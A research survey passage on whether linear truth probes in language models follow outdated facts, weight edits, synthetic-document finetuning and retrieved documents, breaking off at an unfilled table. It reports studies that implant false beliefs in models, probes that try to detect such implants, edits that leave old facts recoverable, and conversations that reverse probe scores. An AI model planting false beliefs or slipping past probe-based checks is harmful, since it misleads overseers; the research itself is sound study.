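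Kazei also pointed out that a correctness probe can appear to recognize outdated answers without doing so. If a test combines easy questions about the past with questions about events after the cutoff, nearly all the right answers belong to the first group, so a probe can score well by detecting whether a question mentions a recent year. To break this link, Kazei added 153 obscure questions from before the cutoff, most of which Qwen3-1.7B got wrong. On those questions, the probe did slightly worse than predictors based on the question.

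By the two-worlds argument, a model has no hidden right answer for a change after its cutoff, so hidden knowledge could only help with changes that the training text covered. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (Hossain, Saha and colleagues, 2026) isolated cases of such changes where a base model favoured the newer office-holder only when the question named a date. Copying a single activation from the dated question into the undated one flipped the answer in 72% to 85% of cases, so the newer name was clearly available. Yet a linear probe trained to recognise these cases from the undated question had an AUROC of only 0.47 to 0.66. If a probe trained for this purpose does so poorly, a general truth probe may not do much better, although it would at least read the two names in separate statements.

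### The missing measurement

None of these studies, and apparently no other published work, fitted a truth direction to stable facts, such as those about cities and translations, and then used it to score the old and new versions of facts that had changed since the cutoff. Elbadry and colleagues trained their correctness probes on the models' own answers about offices and clubs, while a truth direction is normally fitted to statements that someone else wrote.

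The closest available test is by Sturgeon and colleagues, who applied probes to once-believed claims, such as the existence of the aether. The probes were fitted to 800 true and 800 false statements from Marks and Tegmark's data. Finetuning Llama 3.3 70B to speak as historical figures raised the claims' probe scores by only 0.05, on a scale where 0 is the average false statement and 1 is the average true one. So scores along a truth direction fitted to stable facts can stay fairly steady while the model's output changes. But this case differs from that of an outdated answer, because modern text contradicts the once-believed claims, whereas the training text supports "Wolf governs Pennsylvania".

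An informative test would compare such stale claims with claims about governors who stayed in office. If a truth probe scores the two groups alike, it doesn't detect outdated answers. If it scores the stale claims lower, the gap would indicate more than a forecast of who would leave office only if it were larger than term limits, elections and unfamiliar names can explain.

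## If the fact is edited into the model, does the truth direction change with it?

The two-worlds argument no longer applies once a developer puts the news that B has taken over into the prompt or the weights. Only experiments can then show whether a truth probe fitted to other facts scores "B holds the office" as true and "A holds the office" as false. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) ran the closest experiments in *Believe It or Not*. They put new facts into a model by three methods and checked the results with truth probes. They used false facts because they wanted to know whether safety researchers can give a model a chosen false belief, so their findings probably don't all apply to real updates.

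### Three ways to change a fact

The easiest method is to state the new fact in the prompt. This leaves the weights alone, and the effect ends with the conversation.

Knowledge editing methods such as ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit instead alter a small part of the weights. They treat a weight matrix in one of the model's MLP blocks as a lookup table. When the model processes the last token of a subject, such as the name of the office, the activation inside the block acts as a key k. The matrix W turns this key into a value Wk, which later layers use to produce "A". The editor works out a value v* that would produce "B" and changes W so that k leads to v*. The smallest change that achieves this is

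W′ = W + (v* − Wk)kᵀ / (k·k)

This is a rank-one update, because the added matrix is one column vector multiplied by one row vector. It also shifts the value for any other key q by (q·k)/(k·k) of the intended change. If k is (1, 1) and q is (1, 0), that fraction is a half. ROME limits these side effects by accounting for which keys are common in ordinary text, and MEMIT spreads edits to many facts over several layers. AlphaEdit allows only changes in the null space of the keys it protects, meaning directions perpendicular to all of them. If q is protected in the example, the update can use (0, 1) as its row vector in place of kᵀ/(k·k), which gives k the full change and q none.

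Synthetic document finetuning is slower and less targeted. Slocum and colleagues wrote a several-paragraph description of a world in which the new fact is true, and had a language model turn it into 40,000 news articles, textbook passages and other documents. They then trained the target model on a mix of these and 40,000 ordinary web pages. The synthetic documents averaged about 500 tokens, so the model processed roughly 20 million tokens about a single fact. In tests with smaller sets, the model usually needed between 2,000 and 10,000 documents to learn the fact. Few real changes get that much coverage, and minor ones, such as a rural ward moving to another province, do not.

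### Truth probes on 24 false facts

The main experiments used Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and 24 false facts, implanted one at a time. The researchers sorted the facts by how plausible they would seem to the model:

| Class | Number of facts | Example of an implanted claim | What the training text says |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the cutoff | 5 | An uprising against Syria's Assad regime failed in December 2024 | Nothing about the event |
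| Before the cutoff | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion protections from the state constitution in 2022 | They voted against doing so |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Contradicts the claim, but only in specialist detail |
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Contradicts the claim everywhere |

For the prompting condition, the researchers had Claude write 20 persuasive system prompts for each fact and kept the one that worked best in a separate test. For the weight edits, they used AlphaEdit and broke each description into single-sentence changes.

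They then trained a logistic probe on the edited model's last-token activations at layer 35. The training data was 200 true and false answers to general-knowledge questions, such as whether a text about a Colombian airline concerns a company or an artist. The probe also worked on the simple statements from Marks and Tegmark's datasets.

For each implanted fact, the researchers wrote 40 multiple-choice questions with two options, one that fits the implanted version and one that fits the original. They appended each option to the question as its answer and used the probe to classify both results as true or false. A question counted towards the implanted fact only if the probe marked the implanted answer true and the original answer false. This rule is strict, since a probe that gave random verdicts would pass only a quarter of the time. A low score is also ambiguous, because a model that accepts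 both versions gets the same score as one that has not changed.

Prompting and synthetic document finetuning both scored high on most facts, but not on the most egregious ones. So the probe usually reversed its classification of the original fact too, which is what a user would want after a real update. AlphaEdit did badly throughout the study, although it wasn't designed for facts with so many parts.

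The question format is one reason not to read too much into the reversal. Each question shows both options, so one answer being right implies that the other is wrong. A probe on the bare statement "A holds the office" gets no such comparison. When Slocum and colleagues replaced the multiple-choice questions with short exchanges that gave only one version, the implanted facts scored more moderately. But the unedited model also accepted many of the false versions in that format, so the probe may have worked less well there.

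The other reason concerns the facts from after the cutoff, for which the researchers chose surprising real events. The false version was generally that the event hadn't happened. For example, the Assad regime fell in December 2024, and the implanted claim was that it survived. Assad also rules Syria in the training text, so the model can accept this claim without changing who holds the office. The unedited model already leaned towards many of these false versions. This class is therefore closer to "A still holds the office" than to "B has taken over", and success on it is only weak evidence that an update can displace an old fact.

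### Does the direction itself move?

Slocum and colleagues fitted their probes to the edited model, so their results don't show whether a probe fitted before an edit would still work after it. *What happens when you train models on false facts*, a post on the forum LessWrong, looked at this in two smaller Llama-3 models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters. It used difference-of-means probes at the middle layer and finetuned the models on documents about three false facts. Probes refitted after finetuning had directions with a cosine similarity above 0.8 to the old ones, so the truth direction stayed much the same.

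Finetuning changed the implanted claim's position along the truth direction, rather than the direction itself. In the larger model, the probability that the probe assigned to "mathematical results depend on where you are" rose from 0.40 to 0.94. The probability for the false baking instructions rose only from 0.09 to 0.47, so a probe with a threshold of 0.5 would still have classified them as false. Before any finetuning, the probe assigned 0.85 to the claim that astronomers discovered a new dwarf planet in 2024, although 2024 was after the model's cutoff and the model had no information about the event.

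Finetuning on false facts also made the probe score unrelated true and false statements closer together. In the larger model, the gap between their average scores, measured on 40 statements, fell from 0.88 to between 0.67 and 0.78. Finetuning on two sets of ordinary dialogue left the gap unchanged, but finetuning on a set of maths problems lowered it to 0.75, so the drop may not be due to the documents being false. A developer who updates a model by further training will probably need to recalibrate its probes, even if every new fact is true.

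### Why do prompted facts pass the probe and then collapse?

The prompted model passed the truth probe on most facts but often abandoned them when challenged. In one transcript, it said that Kansas voters had approved the amendment by 52% to 48%. The user then said that a model with false beliefs had written this answer, and asked what was wrong with it. The model, whose weights had held the correct result throughout, replied that voters had rejected the amendment, with 59% against. Finetuned models mostly kept to the implanted version, both when a prompt warned them that their training had included something false and during four-turn debates with another language model.

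If the probe measured which version the weights contain, it should have rejected the prompted facts. It accepted them, so it must have been tracking something that a system prompt can change. It may have tracked what the prompt asserts, which is the fourth possible target in the first section's table. Or it may have tracked the answer the model would currently give, as some probes did in the secret-bit game when they followed the prescribed answer instead of the true bit. These two targets agree in this experiment because the prompted model usually repeated what the prompt said.

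Slocum and colleagues also applied the probe after adding the warning about false training to the prompt, and the results fit either explanation. Scores for the implanted facts fell, more for prompted facts than for finetuned ones. The probe's output changed along with the model's answers, although the weights stayed the same.

The role-playing study by Sturgeon and colleagues gives some support to the first explanation, because claims that the same model made in character still scored close to falsehoods. Perhaps presenting a claim as fact in the prompt changes the probe's score, while assigning the model a character doesn't. The two studies used different probes and statement formats, so the comparison is imperfect. A better experiment would use two system prompts that lead to the same answer, one asserting that the amendment passed and the other ordering the model to lie about it.

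Whichever explanation is right, a high score on a standard probe is weak evidence that an update has reached the model's stored knowledge. It may show only that the model treats the claim as correct in this conversation. The same issue arises with retrieved documents and users' claims, which the next section covers. *How Can You Tell if You've Instilled a False Belief in Your LLM?* argues that models have a collection of belief-like tendencies rather than a single belief that a test could measure. For example, a model used the prompted facts to write code and make estimates but gave them up when asked to be critical.

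Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, read activations with a different method, a Jacobian lens, and got a different result for prompted facts. For each layer, the lens has a matrix that estimates how a change in that layer's activations would affect the final layer. Multiplying an activation by this matrix and then applying the model's usual output step gives a list of words that the activation would make more likely. They measured how strongly words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken" came up.

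When they put a false fact between special tags in Qwen3-8B's system prompt, words for falsehood came up in the lens much more than without the fact. The model evidently registered the claim as false even though the prompt presented it as fact. This seems to contradict the Llama 3.3 70B result, but the models differ and the prompts were very different. Slocum and colleagues used the most convincing of 20 prompts, while this prompt held one bare sentence. It's also possible that an activation carries both signals at once, so that a truth probe marks a claim as true in context while the lens still shows words for falsehood.

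Sutradhar and Roger then tried to make prompted facts work like learned ones. They finetuned Qwen3-8B on synthetic documents about many false facts, putting each document's fact in the tags before it. They measured how often the model acted on a new fact without citing the prompt as its source. On simple questions, this rose from 9% for the original model to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000. The words for falsehood also mostly disappeared from the lens, even for facts that weren't in the training set.

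Results were weakest for facts dated after the cutoff, because the model tended to say that it had got them from the prompt. Sutradhar and Roger count this as a failure because they want the model to treat the fact as its own knowledge. But "according to the information provided, B holds the office" is a good answer for someone who wants the model to know that B has taken over.

### Can a probe learn to expose an implanted fact?

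A standard probe is fitted to ordinary facts, so it can miss signs that are specific to implanted ones. Slocum and colleagues therefore trained "adversarial probes" to find any direction that separates implanted falsehoods from truths. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 ordinary, non-implanted facts. They trained each probe at layer 15 on 59 of these 60 topics and tested it on the remaining one. They included the true implants to keep the probe from simply learning to recognise synthetic training.

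These probes exposed most of the false implants, whichever method was used. The exceptions were the most plausible facts implanted by document finetuning, where the probes missed all five from after the cutoff and three of the five from before it. Slocum and colleagues describe these facts as linearly indistinguishable from genuine knowledge, which is a little strong for a test with five facts in each class. A probe that could expose 30% of all after-cutoff facts would still miss all five about one time in six.

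The after-cutoff result is close to what the two-worlds argument predicts, because the same documents would have produced the same weights if the uprising against Assad had really failed. A probe could detect that such a fact is false only if documents about false events differed in some general way from documents about true ones. The result suggests that any such difference was too small for the probe to use, but it isn't evidence that the fact is especially firmly embedded in the model.

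The before-cutoff facts are more informative about updates, because the training text contradicts them, just as it contradicts "B holds the office". The probes flagged only some of them as false. In the larger model, how well an edit worked depended heavily on how plausible the fact was. The probability that the unedited model gave to the false answer explained about 60% of the variation in success on most of the behavioural measures. Editing in B as the new officeholder should therefore be easier if B was already the favourite to succeed A.

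Slocum and colleagues warn that a fact can be distinguishable without the model disbelieving it. Their analysis supports this warning, because it suggests that the adversarial probe relied partly on style. They broke down the probe's direction with a sparse autoencoder, which splits activations into more interpretable features. Some of these features concerned conspiracy theories and false geographical claims, as one would expect of a truth probe. Others responded to hypothetical scenarios, or to whether something is normal or surprising. The synthetic documents contained many more words such as "unexpected" than ordinary web text, and the probe may have detected this difference. News of a surprising election result would also contain many such words, so this kind of probe could flag a true update.

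When the researchers left the true implants out of the probe's training data, the probe detected more of the before-cutoff facts but still missed the after-cutoff ones. Without those implants, it could use any trace of synthetic training as a clue, even one unrelated to falsehood. Weight edits also leave traces. *Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024) found that hidden states distinguish edited facts from unedited ones, and attributed this to the model's unusually high confidence in the edited facts.

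### Weight edits leave much of the old fact in place

AlphaEdit's poor results in *Believe It or Not* came from descriptions with many connected claims. Weight edits are designed for simple changes, such as an office passing from one person to another. Edited models nearly always give the new answer to direct questions about such facts, but the old answer often comes back.

Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, call this superficial editing. Their example is a model edited to name Donald Trump instead of Joe Biden as president. It answered correctly when asked to complete "The President of the United States is", but reverted to Biden when the words "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" came first. For their main test, they took false edits from CounterFact that Llama-3-8B had accepted, and put one of three texts before the question. The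 table gives the share of edits for which the model returned to the old answer:

| Method | After a Wikipedia summary about the old answer | After repeating the old answer | After a question naming the old answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 55% | 62% | 38% |
| MEMIT | 53% | 40% | 37% |
| AlphaEdit | 73% | 68% | 35% |
| Ordinary finetuning | 49% | 31% | 29% |

Without these texts, all four methods produced the new answer every time. But the percentages overstate how often edits fail in general, because Xie and colleagues built the test set from cases in which the model had reverted to the old answer. Every added text also contains the old answer, so the model may sometimes have copied it from the prompt instead of recalling it.

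They traced the reversions to two places in the model. At the subject's last token, the added text made the new answer build up more slowly in roughly layers 5 to 15, while the old answer remained weak there. In later layers, certain attention heads brought information about the old answer to the end of the prompt, where the model produces its output. The edit had changed what the model looked up for the subject, but other parts of the model could still supply the old answer.

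Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, found a way to restore the old answer without changing the prompt. They edited false facts into three models with ROME and MEMIT, then searched for weights in the edited layer that they could set to zero to undo the edits. The same positions had to work for 3,000 different edits. They tested this mask on 1,700 other edits not used in the search.

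The masks removed between 4.5% and 15.3% of the edited layer's weights. With the mask in place, the old answer was again more probable than the new one for 68% to 82% of the unseen edits, depending on the model and method, compared with at most 7% before masking. When Holmov and colleagues ran ROME with the mask already active, the share of successful edits fell from 98% to 38%.

They explain this by saying that the edits hijack attention. In GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model, a ROME edit increased the edited layer's contribution to the answer to about 35 times its normal size. Attention in later layers then concentrated on this signal, and the new answer reached an average probability of 0.87, compared with 0.045 for the original facts in the unedited model. The later MLP blocks behaved much as before. In Llama-3.2, the signal at the edited layer was only slightly stronger than normal, but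 attention rose sharply in layers 19 to 21. The mask removed the extra attention in both models.

ROME changes a single matrix and leaves the rest of the model unchanged, so it isn't surprising that the old fact survived somewhere. The more important result is that the same few weights sustain edits to unrelated facts, which is hard to explain if each edit replaces one stored fact with another. But more than a third of ROME edits still succeeded with the mask in place, so edits must also take effect by other routes. Holmov and colleagues did not test AlphaEdit.

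The old answer can also survive in related facts. Baser, Divakaran and Gurusamy (2025), in *ThinkEval*, give the example of a model edited so that Harry Potter attended the American school Ilvermorny. If the model still says that he was in Gryffindor, and that Gryffindor is a house at Hogwarts, the old answer can be inferred. In their case study of AlphaEdit, chains of related questions recovered the original fact in over 80% of samples. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) reports a more basic problem. Edited models often give the new answer even when a "not" in the question makes that answer wrong. This suggests that the edit links a name to a subject largely regardless of what the sentence says about them.

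None of these studies fitted a truth probe. The toy model of Ravfogel and colleagues from the second section gives an idea of what one might find. That model judges a statement by two lookups, the attribute that belongs to the subject and the subject that belongs to the attribute. Suppose an edit changes the first lookup, so that the office now leads to B. The second lookup stays the same, so A still leads to the office and B leads to some other subject z. The sums for the two statements become

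"office, A": −office + office + B − A = B − A

"office, B": −office + z + B − B = z − office

Each sum has squared length 2, halfway between 0 for a match and 4 for a full mismatch. After rescaling, the component a probe can read has length 0.63 for both claims, compared with 0.71 for true statements and 0.58 for false ones. So in the toy model, an edit in one direction leaves "A holds the office" and "B holds the office" with the same intermediate score, even though the model would output B if asked who holds it. Real models are much more complicated, but an edited model's answer may well be a poor predictor of how a truth probe scores the two claims.

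### Which findings should carry over to real updates?

The main result for synthetic document finetuning should apply to true facts as well. The training procedure is the same whether or not a document is true, and a true update should be easier to learn because it fits with other news from the same period. In the adversarial test, true facts were implanted with the same procedure, and the probes generally classified them as true. Because the procedure also works with false documents, a truth probe offers little protection if false reports of a change get into the new training text. Slocum and colleagues added notices to the synthetic documents saying that they were false, and models still accepted all but the egregious facts. It also made little difference whether the documents cited well-known institutions or invented ones.

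The failures on egregious facts are less relevant to facts that changed after training, because an inverse cube law of gravity would contradict a great deal of physics, whereas a change of officeholder is expected. *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs* (2026) makes a similar criticism of the usual tests for weight edits. It points out that moving the United Kingdom from Europe to Oceania, as one such test does, conflicts with many facts the model learned in training and so causes unrealistic failures. Some of the old facts recovered in *ThinkEval* were probably recovered for the same reason.

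The old fact should also survive a weight edit that records a real change, because ROME would change the same matrix in the same way for a true update. But for real changes, some of this survival is desirable. A false edit is meant to replace the original fact completely, whereas "A held the office in 2023" remains true after B takes over. After the edit, the model should represent the undated claim that A holds the office as false and the dated claim as true. Neither Slocum and colleagues nor the studies of weight edits tested for that combination.

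Some researchers have tested real updates, but only by checking the models' answers. *From Fact Overwriting to Knowledge Evolution* (2026) includes MQuAKE-T, a set of questions about facts that changed over time. It also uses a multiple-choice test that shows the old and new answers together and requires the model to describe the subject before choosing, which tends to bring back the old knowledge. Researchers could easily combine this test with a truth probe, but no published work seems to have done so for real updates.

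The closest indirect evidence comes from *The Future of Facts*. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught eight open models invented facts, such as the cure for an invented disease, then continued training on the same sentences with a new answer. The models gave the new answer to open questions, but when asked whether a particular answer was correct, they tended to say yes to both the old and new answers. Davidson and colleagues call this a multi-verse state and report related patterns in commercial models on real data, including weekly music charts.

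A truth probe's task is closer to judging a stated answer than to producing one. If probes behave the same way, "A holds the office" and "B holds the office" would both score as true after an update. In Slocum and colleagues' *Believe It or Not*, however, the standard probe usually rejected the original fact. The format may explain the difference, because Davidson and colleagues asked about one answer at a time, while Slocum and colleagues showed both options. The type of fact could matter too, since a disease can have two cures but most offices have only one holder.

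The training text probably matters too. Davidson and colleagues used sentences that never indicated that the old answer was no longer correct. News about a change of government usually names both people and reports that one has replaced the other, so a model that continues training on it gets direct evidence against the old claim. Many other changes get no such coverage. For example, a company directory may list only the new owner, and after training on that, a truth probe could plausibly classify both the old and new ownership claims as true.

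## When a document or conversation contradicts training, which does the truth direction follow?

Many deployed models can run a search and add the results to the prompt before they answer, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. If a result is a 2025 news report about B, the prompt contradicts what the model learned in training, which researchers call a knowledge conflict. A truth probe might still score "A holds the office" as true, in line with the training text, or it might follow the report. Slocum and colleagues found that their probe usually followed false facts in a system prompt.

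Models' answers mostly follow the document. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, put one false sentence, such as a wrong name for a film's director, before each of 450 questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false answer 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. These rates fell to 85.1% and 84.0% when the model had already answered the question in an earlier turn. In a further test on 100 of the questions, telling the model to ignore the document and use its own knowledge lowered them to 7.6% and 6.1%. The stored answer is therefore still available while the document is in the prompt, and a truth direction could follow either the stored answer or the document.

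### Can a probe detect the conflict?

Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts*, tested whether Llama 3 8B's activations show when a document conflicts with the model's stored answer. They first asked each question without a document to find the stored answer, then asked it again with a passage that either supported or contradicted that answer. They used a logistic probe to distinguish the two kinds of prompt from the activations at the last token, before the model began to answer.

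The probe's accuracy was at chance in the early layers, began to rise around layer 8 and peaked at about 90% in layers 13 and 14. A second probe, applied only to prompts with contradicting passages, predicted whether the model would give the passage's answer or the stored one. Its accuracy rose until layer 16. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the model chooses a source after it detects the conflict. That order is plausible, but a gap of two or three layers between the peaks of two different probes is weak evidence for it.

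The main accuracy figure comes from NQSwap, a dataset built by replacing the correct name in a real passage with a different one. This can make the passage inconsistent. An article about A's career, for example, still describes A after B's name is swapped in. The probe may partly detect this mismatch, which a real report of B's election wouldn't contain. Even a perfect conflict probe would show only that the prompt conflicts with the model's stored knowledge, not which of them is right.

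### Invented changes to Python

Facts about software can change after training because libraries often remove or rename functions. In *That's Deprecated!*, Bae, Churchwell and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters solve Python problems. They then gave each model the same problem again with a notice that one of the functions in its solution no longer existed. The notices were all invented, so the study doesn't cover functions that a library really removed.

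All three models usually kept using the function. When the notice also named a replacement, the 8-billion-parameter model was more likely than the others to use both the old and the new function in the same program. Similarly, Davidson and colleagues found that models accepted both an old and a new answer after further training.

The researchers ran a similar test on capital cities. A bare statement that a country had a different capital changed the largest model's answer in 0.5% of cases. Phrasing it as a recent change, such as saying a city "has just become" the capital, raised the rate only to 2.4%. In the smallest model, that phrasing lowered the rate from 47.7% to 4.3%. So presenting a claim as news doesn't necessarily make a model more likely to accept it. These rates are far below Jeripity Venkata's, probably because capitals are so well known and the models are older and smaller.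 On Olympic gold medallists, the same models mostly followed the prompt.

To test whether a probe for the conflict transfers between subjects, Bae and colleagues then trained one on the questions about capitals and medallists and tested it on code. Accuracy stayed near 50% in most layers but reached 80.65% within layers 18 to 21 of the largest model. This is the best result from many layers of three models, so it probably overstates how well such a probe would transfer to new data.

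It's also unclear what this probe detects. The researchers say it predicts which source the answer relies on, but the labels seem to record whether the prompt contained a conflict. Their code data consists of 234 conflicting statements and 234 true ones. Labels based on the source would probably be less balanced, because the models ignored most of the conflicting notices.

Finally, they tried to control which source the model used. They took the difference between the average activations on conflicting and ordinary prompts, kept the part along the probe's direction, and added it to or subtracted it from the model's activations. With the probe trained on questions, this switched the source in 12.6% of coding cases for the largest model and in less than 3% for the other two. With a probe trained on the same dataset as the test, the highest rate was 23.1%.

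A direction that detects a conflict may have little influence on how the model resolves it. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes earlier work that may help explain this. Some attention heads favour stored knowledge and others favour the prompt, but the heads can switch roles when the degree of conflict changes slightly. A model can also resolve a conflict without telling the user, so *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026) scores which answer the model chooses separately from whether its answer or reasoning mentions the conflict.

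### How much does a document change the truth direction?

Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, measured how a document changes the difference between true and false completions. They wrote four prompts for each statement. Two told the model to support the statement and two told it to refute it, and one prompt in each pair included a document. They recorded the activations at the end of each prompt and subtracted the false completion's from the true one's:

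v = a(true) − a(false)

This gives one vector with the document and one without it. The researchers compared the two by their angle and their relative magnitude:

θ = arccos[ v(doc)·v(none) / (|v(doc)| |v(none)|) ]

m = |v(doc)|² / |v(none)|²

If v(none) is (2, 0) and v(doc) is (2, 2), the angle is 45 degrees and the relative magnitude is 8/4 = 2. A value above 1 means the document moves the two completions further apart.

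In all four models, the angle between the vectors was roughly 90 degrees in the early layers and became much smaller in the middle layers, though it never reached zero. It then either stayed level or grew again, depending on the model and the documents. In Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Nemo-12B, the angle began to fall around layer 9 and was smallest near layer 15. In the two smaller models, Qwen3-4B and SmolLM3-3B, it was smallest between layers 20 and 25.

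Documents consistently produced larger angles when they contradicted stored knowledge than when they agreed with it. In every model except SmolLM3, the angle for contradicting documents also grew again in the later layers. In Llama's last layer, a contradicting document turned the vector 13 to 22 degrees further than irrelevant or meaningless text did, while a supporting document turned it at most 2.5 degrees further and sometimes 10 degrees less. The relative magnitude showed no such pattern. It was higher for supporting documents than for contradicting ones in Llama's last layer (1.34 and 1.20), but lower in SmolLM3 (1.16 and 1.26).

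Neither measure shows whether the document or the stored answer prevailed. Suppose the vector has three components, which reflect the instruction to support or refute the statement, whether the model represents the statement as true, and anything else. Without a document, the vector is (2, 1, 0). One document reverses the truth component, giving (2, −1, 0). Another changes only the unrelated component, giving (2, 1, 3). The angle is 53 degrees in both cases, although only the first document overturned the stored answer. The relative magnitudes are 1 and 2.8, but a document that made both changes, giving (2, −1, 3), would also score 2.8.

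The angle and magnitude measure how much a document changes the difference between supporting and refuting a statement. They don't depend on whether the statement is true, because swapping the labels "true" and "false" would reverse both vectors and leave the angle and magnitude unchanged. Adarsh and colleagues also found no consistent link between either measure and the model's output probabilities. They suggest that a large angle in the later layers could serve as a warning that a retrieved document conflicts with stored knowledge, which is a more realistic use.

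Computing a new direction for each prompt can also be misleading. Jayabahu refitted probes for 14 versions of the system prompt in the secret-bit game. Their scores on rival trials varied so widely that some prompts seemed to reverse how the model represents the bit. But one probe, fitted on a reference prompt and left unchanged, had an AUROC of at least 0.875 on all 14. A new direction after refitting therefore doesn't mean that the old one has stopped working. Keeping one probe fixed and changing only the prompt is a better way to find out which source the truth direction follows.

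### Fixed probes and facts in the prompt

Schouten and colleagues trained probes on answers to school science questions with no supporting facts in the prompt, then tested the same probes with supporting facts added. For a question about when New York has its shortest days, for example, they added that the city is in the northern hemisphere and that December is in its winter. With supporting facts present, a logistic regression probe in one of the better layers of Llama-2-7B gave right answers an average score of 0.78 and wrong answers 0.24.

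The closest thing to a knowledge conflict was a version in which the prompt called the same facts incorrect. Right answers then averaged 0.59 and wrong answers 0.41, so the denial shrank the gap from 0.54 to 0.18 but didn't reverse it. Stored knowledge could account for the remaining gap, since the model may have learned when New York's shortest days are. The probe's output is best described here as a compromise between the prompt and stored knowledge.

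Irrelevant text also changed the scores. Schouten and colleagues divided the change caused by an irrelevant passage by the change caused by the relevant facts:

error = |p(answer after irrelevant text) − p(answer alone)| / |p(answer after relevant facts) − p(answer alone)|

The result was 1.04 for random characters and 0.90 for unrelated facts, so irrelevant text changed the score about as much as the relevant facts did. For the best probe trained with supporting facts in the prompt, the results were 0.52 and 0.58. A change in a probe's score after a search is therefore weak evidence that the model used the retrieved document, especially if the probe was trained only on bare statements.

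Two other results make it more likely that a report about B would affect the score. After the open model OLMo-7B was further trained to follow instructions, as most deployed models are, scores in its later layers depended more on whether the prompt affirmed or denied a fact. In Llama-2-13B, moving the activations for a supporting fact towards "false" lowered the scores of the answers that depended on it by up to about ten percentage points. So representing "B was sworn in on Monday" as true probably helps to raise the score of "B holds the office".

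*Probing the Geometry of Truth* fitted probes to Llama-3.1-8B using simple statements about subjects such as cities, animals and translations, then tested whether they also work when the answer is in a supplied text. The probes generally did better than chance on science and yes-or-no questions that each came with a passage, and on summaries of news articles.

This shows that a truth direction isn't limited to bare statements, but it doesn't show that the direction follows the text. Science passages usually agree with what the model has learned, so a probe that didn't use the passage could give the same results. Fitting a probe only on ally trials in the secret-bit game has the same problem. Whether a news summary is true depends more on the text, but the true summaries came from the original dataset and the false ones from a separate collection of errors made by summarization systems, so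 a probe could have used differences in style.

The same study put worked examples with wrong answers in the prompt. When three of the five examples were wrong, the probes classified answers to exam questions about as well as when all five were right. So false statements in a prompt don't necessarily disrupt a probe's scores for other questions.

### How scores change over a conversation

The clearest evidence that a conversation can reverse a truth direction comes from Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. They used Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, and questions with a yes or no answer. They gave the model each question with each answer in turn, and a logistic probe scored the activations at the word "Yes" or "No". Their margin score adds up the difference between the correct and incorrect answers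 over all questions:

margin = Σ [ score(correct answer) − score(incorrect answer) ]

If the correct answer to a question scores 2 and the incorrect one scores −1.5, the question contributes 3.5 to the margin. If the scores change to −0.5 and 1 after a conversation, it contributes −1.5. A negative margin means that, overall, the probe scores incorrect answers higher than correct ones.

The researchers began with a short prompt in which a user announces that it is "opposite day" and the model starts giving false answers. A probe fitted without this prompt soon ranked false answers to basic science questions above true ones. It may have been tracking which answer suited the conversation. To rule this out, the researchers fitted a new probe on a mixture of ordinary and opposite-day questions, always using the true answers as labels. This is much like Jayabahu's remedy of fitting a probe on cases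 where the properties it might be tracking differ.

The new probe still reversed in longer conversations. In one, a model gradually comes to describe itself as conscious. In another, it describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. As each conversation went on, the margin for questions about its topic became negative, while the margin for general science questions stayed roughly the same. The model's own answers changed similarly, with accuracy falling from 77.8% to zero on the chakra questions but only from 99% to 95% on general questions. The chakra conversation is the better test, because nobody can be sure whether a model has experiences.

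For both conversations, the researchers inserted existing scripts into the prompt as though Gemma had written the replies. The result was much the same when they held a similar conversation about consciousness with Gemma itself. The reversal can therefore happen even when the model didn't generate the false claims, and a document or message that imitates the model's earlier replies could have a similar effect.

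The scores depended heavily on how the text presented the claims. After a science fiction story about a civilization inside the sun, the scores for related questions hardly changed. A story about a language model that becomes conscious had a somewhat larger effect, but a much smaller one than the conversations did. In a scripted debate between two copies of a model, the scores switched back and forth depending on which side the model was taking. Adding an exchange in which the model criticised its own claims about chakras moved the scores part of the way back.

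Lampinen and colleagues think that the representations adapt to the role a model is playing, and that the changes don't amount to a new belief. This explanation fits the debate well, but it fits less well with the results of Sturgeon and colleagues, in which claims that Llama 3.3 70B made as a historical figure still scored close to falsehoods. One possible reason is that the chakra conversation built a case for particular claims over many turns, whereas the historical role came from finetuning. The two studies also used different models and probed different positions.

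The effect was weaker in a model with 12 billion parameters and almost absent in one with 4 billion, so results from small models may understate it. But the main results rest on only a few conversations, some of them quite strange. They show that a truth probe can reverse on one topic while still working on others, but not how often this happens in ordinary use. An operator who checks a probe during a conversation with a few basic science questions could easily miss the reversal.

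### Do changeable facts give way more easily?

None of these probe studies compared facts that can change, such as who is prime minister, with facts that can't, such as Napoleon's birthplace. Studies of models' outputs have had conflicting results on whether models accept new information more readily when the fact is one that can change.

In *DYNAMICQA*, Marjanović, Yu and colleagues (2024) found that altered passages shifted models' answers most for static facts, the reverse of what one might expect. They counted a fact as static if nobody had changed its entry in Wikidata, and as changeable if editors had changed it more than once. They took a Wikipedia passage that contained each answer, replaced the answer with a similar name, and gave the altered passage to three models with about 7 billion parameters. According to Augenstein (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation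 of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, changeability was the strongest and most consistent sign that a passage would have little effect, stronger than the subject's popularity. Jeripity Venkata gives the correlation as −0.27, which would account for only about 7% of the variation.

Fierro and colleagues found the opposite in their MuLan dataset. They selected facts that a model had answered correctly and with high confidence, then gave it prompts of the form "Imagine that [new fact]. Then, [question]". An update succeeded if the model's answer exactly matched the new one. The table compares changeable facts with fixed facts that have a single answer:

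| Model | Successful updates, fixed facts | Successful updates, changeable facts |
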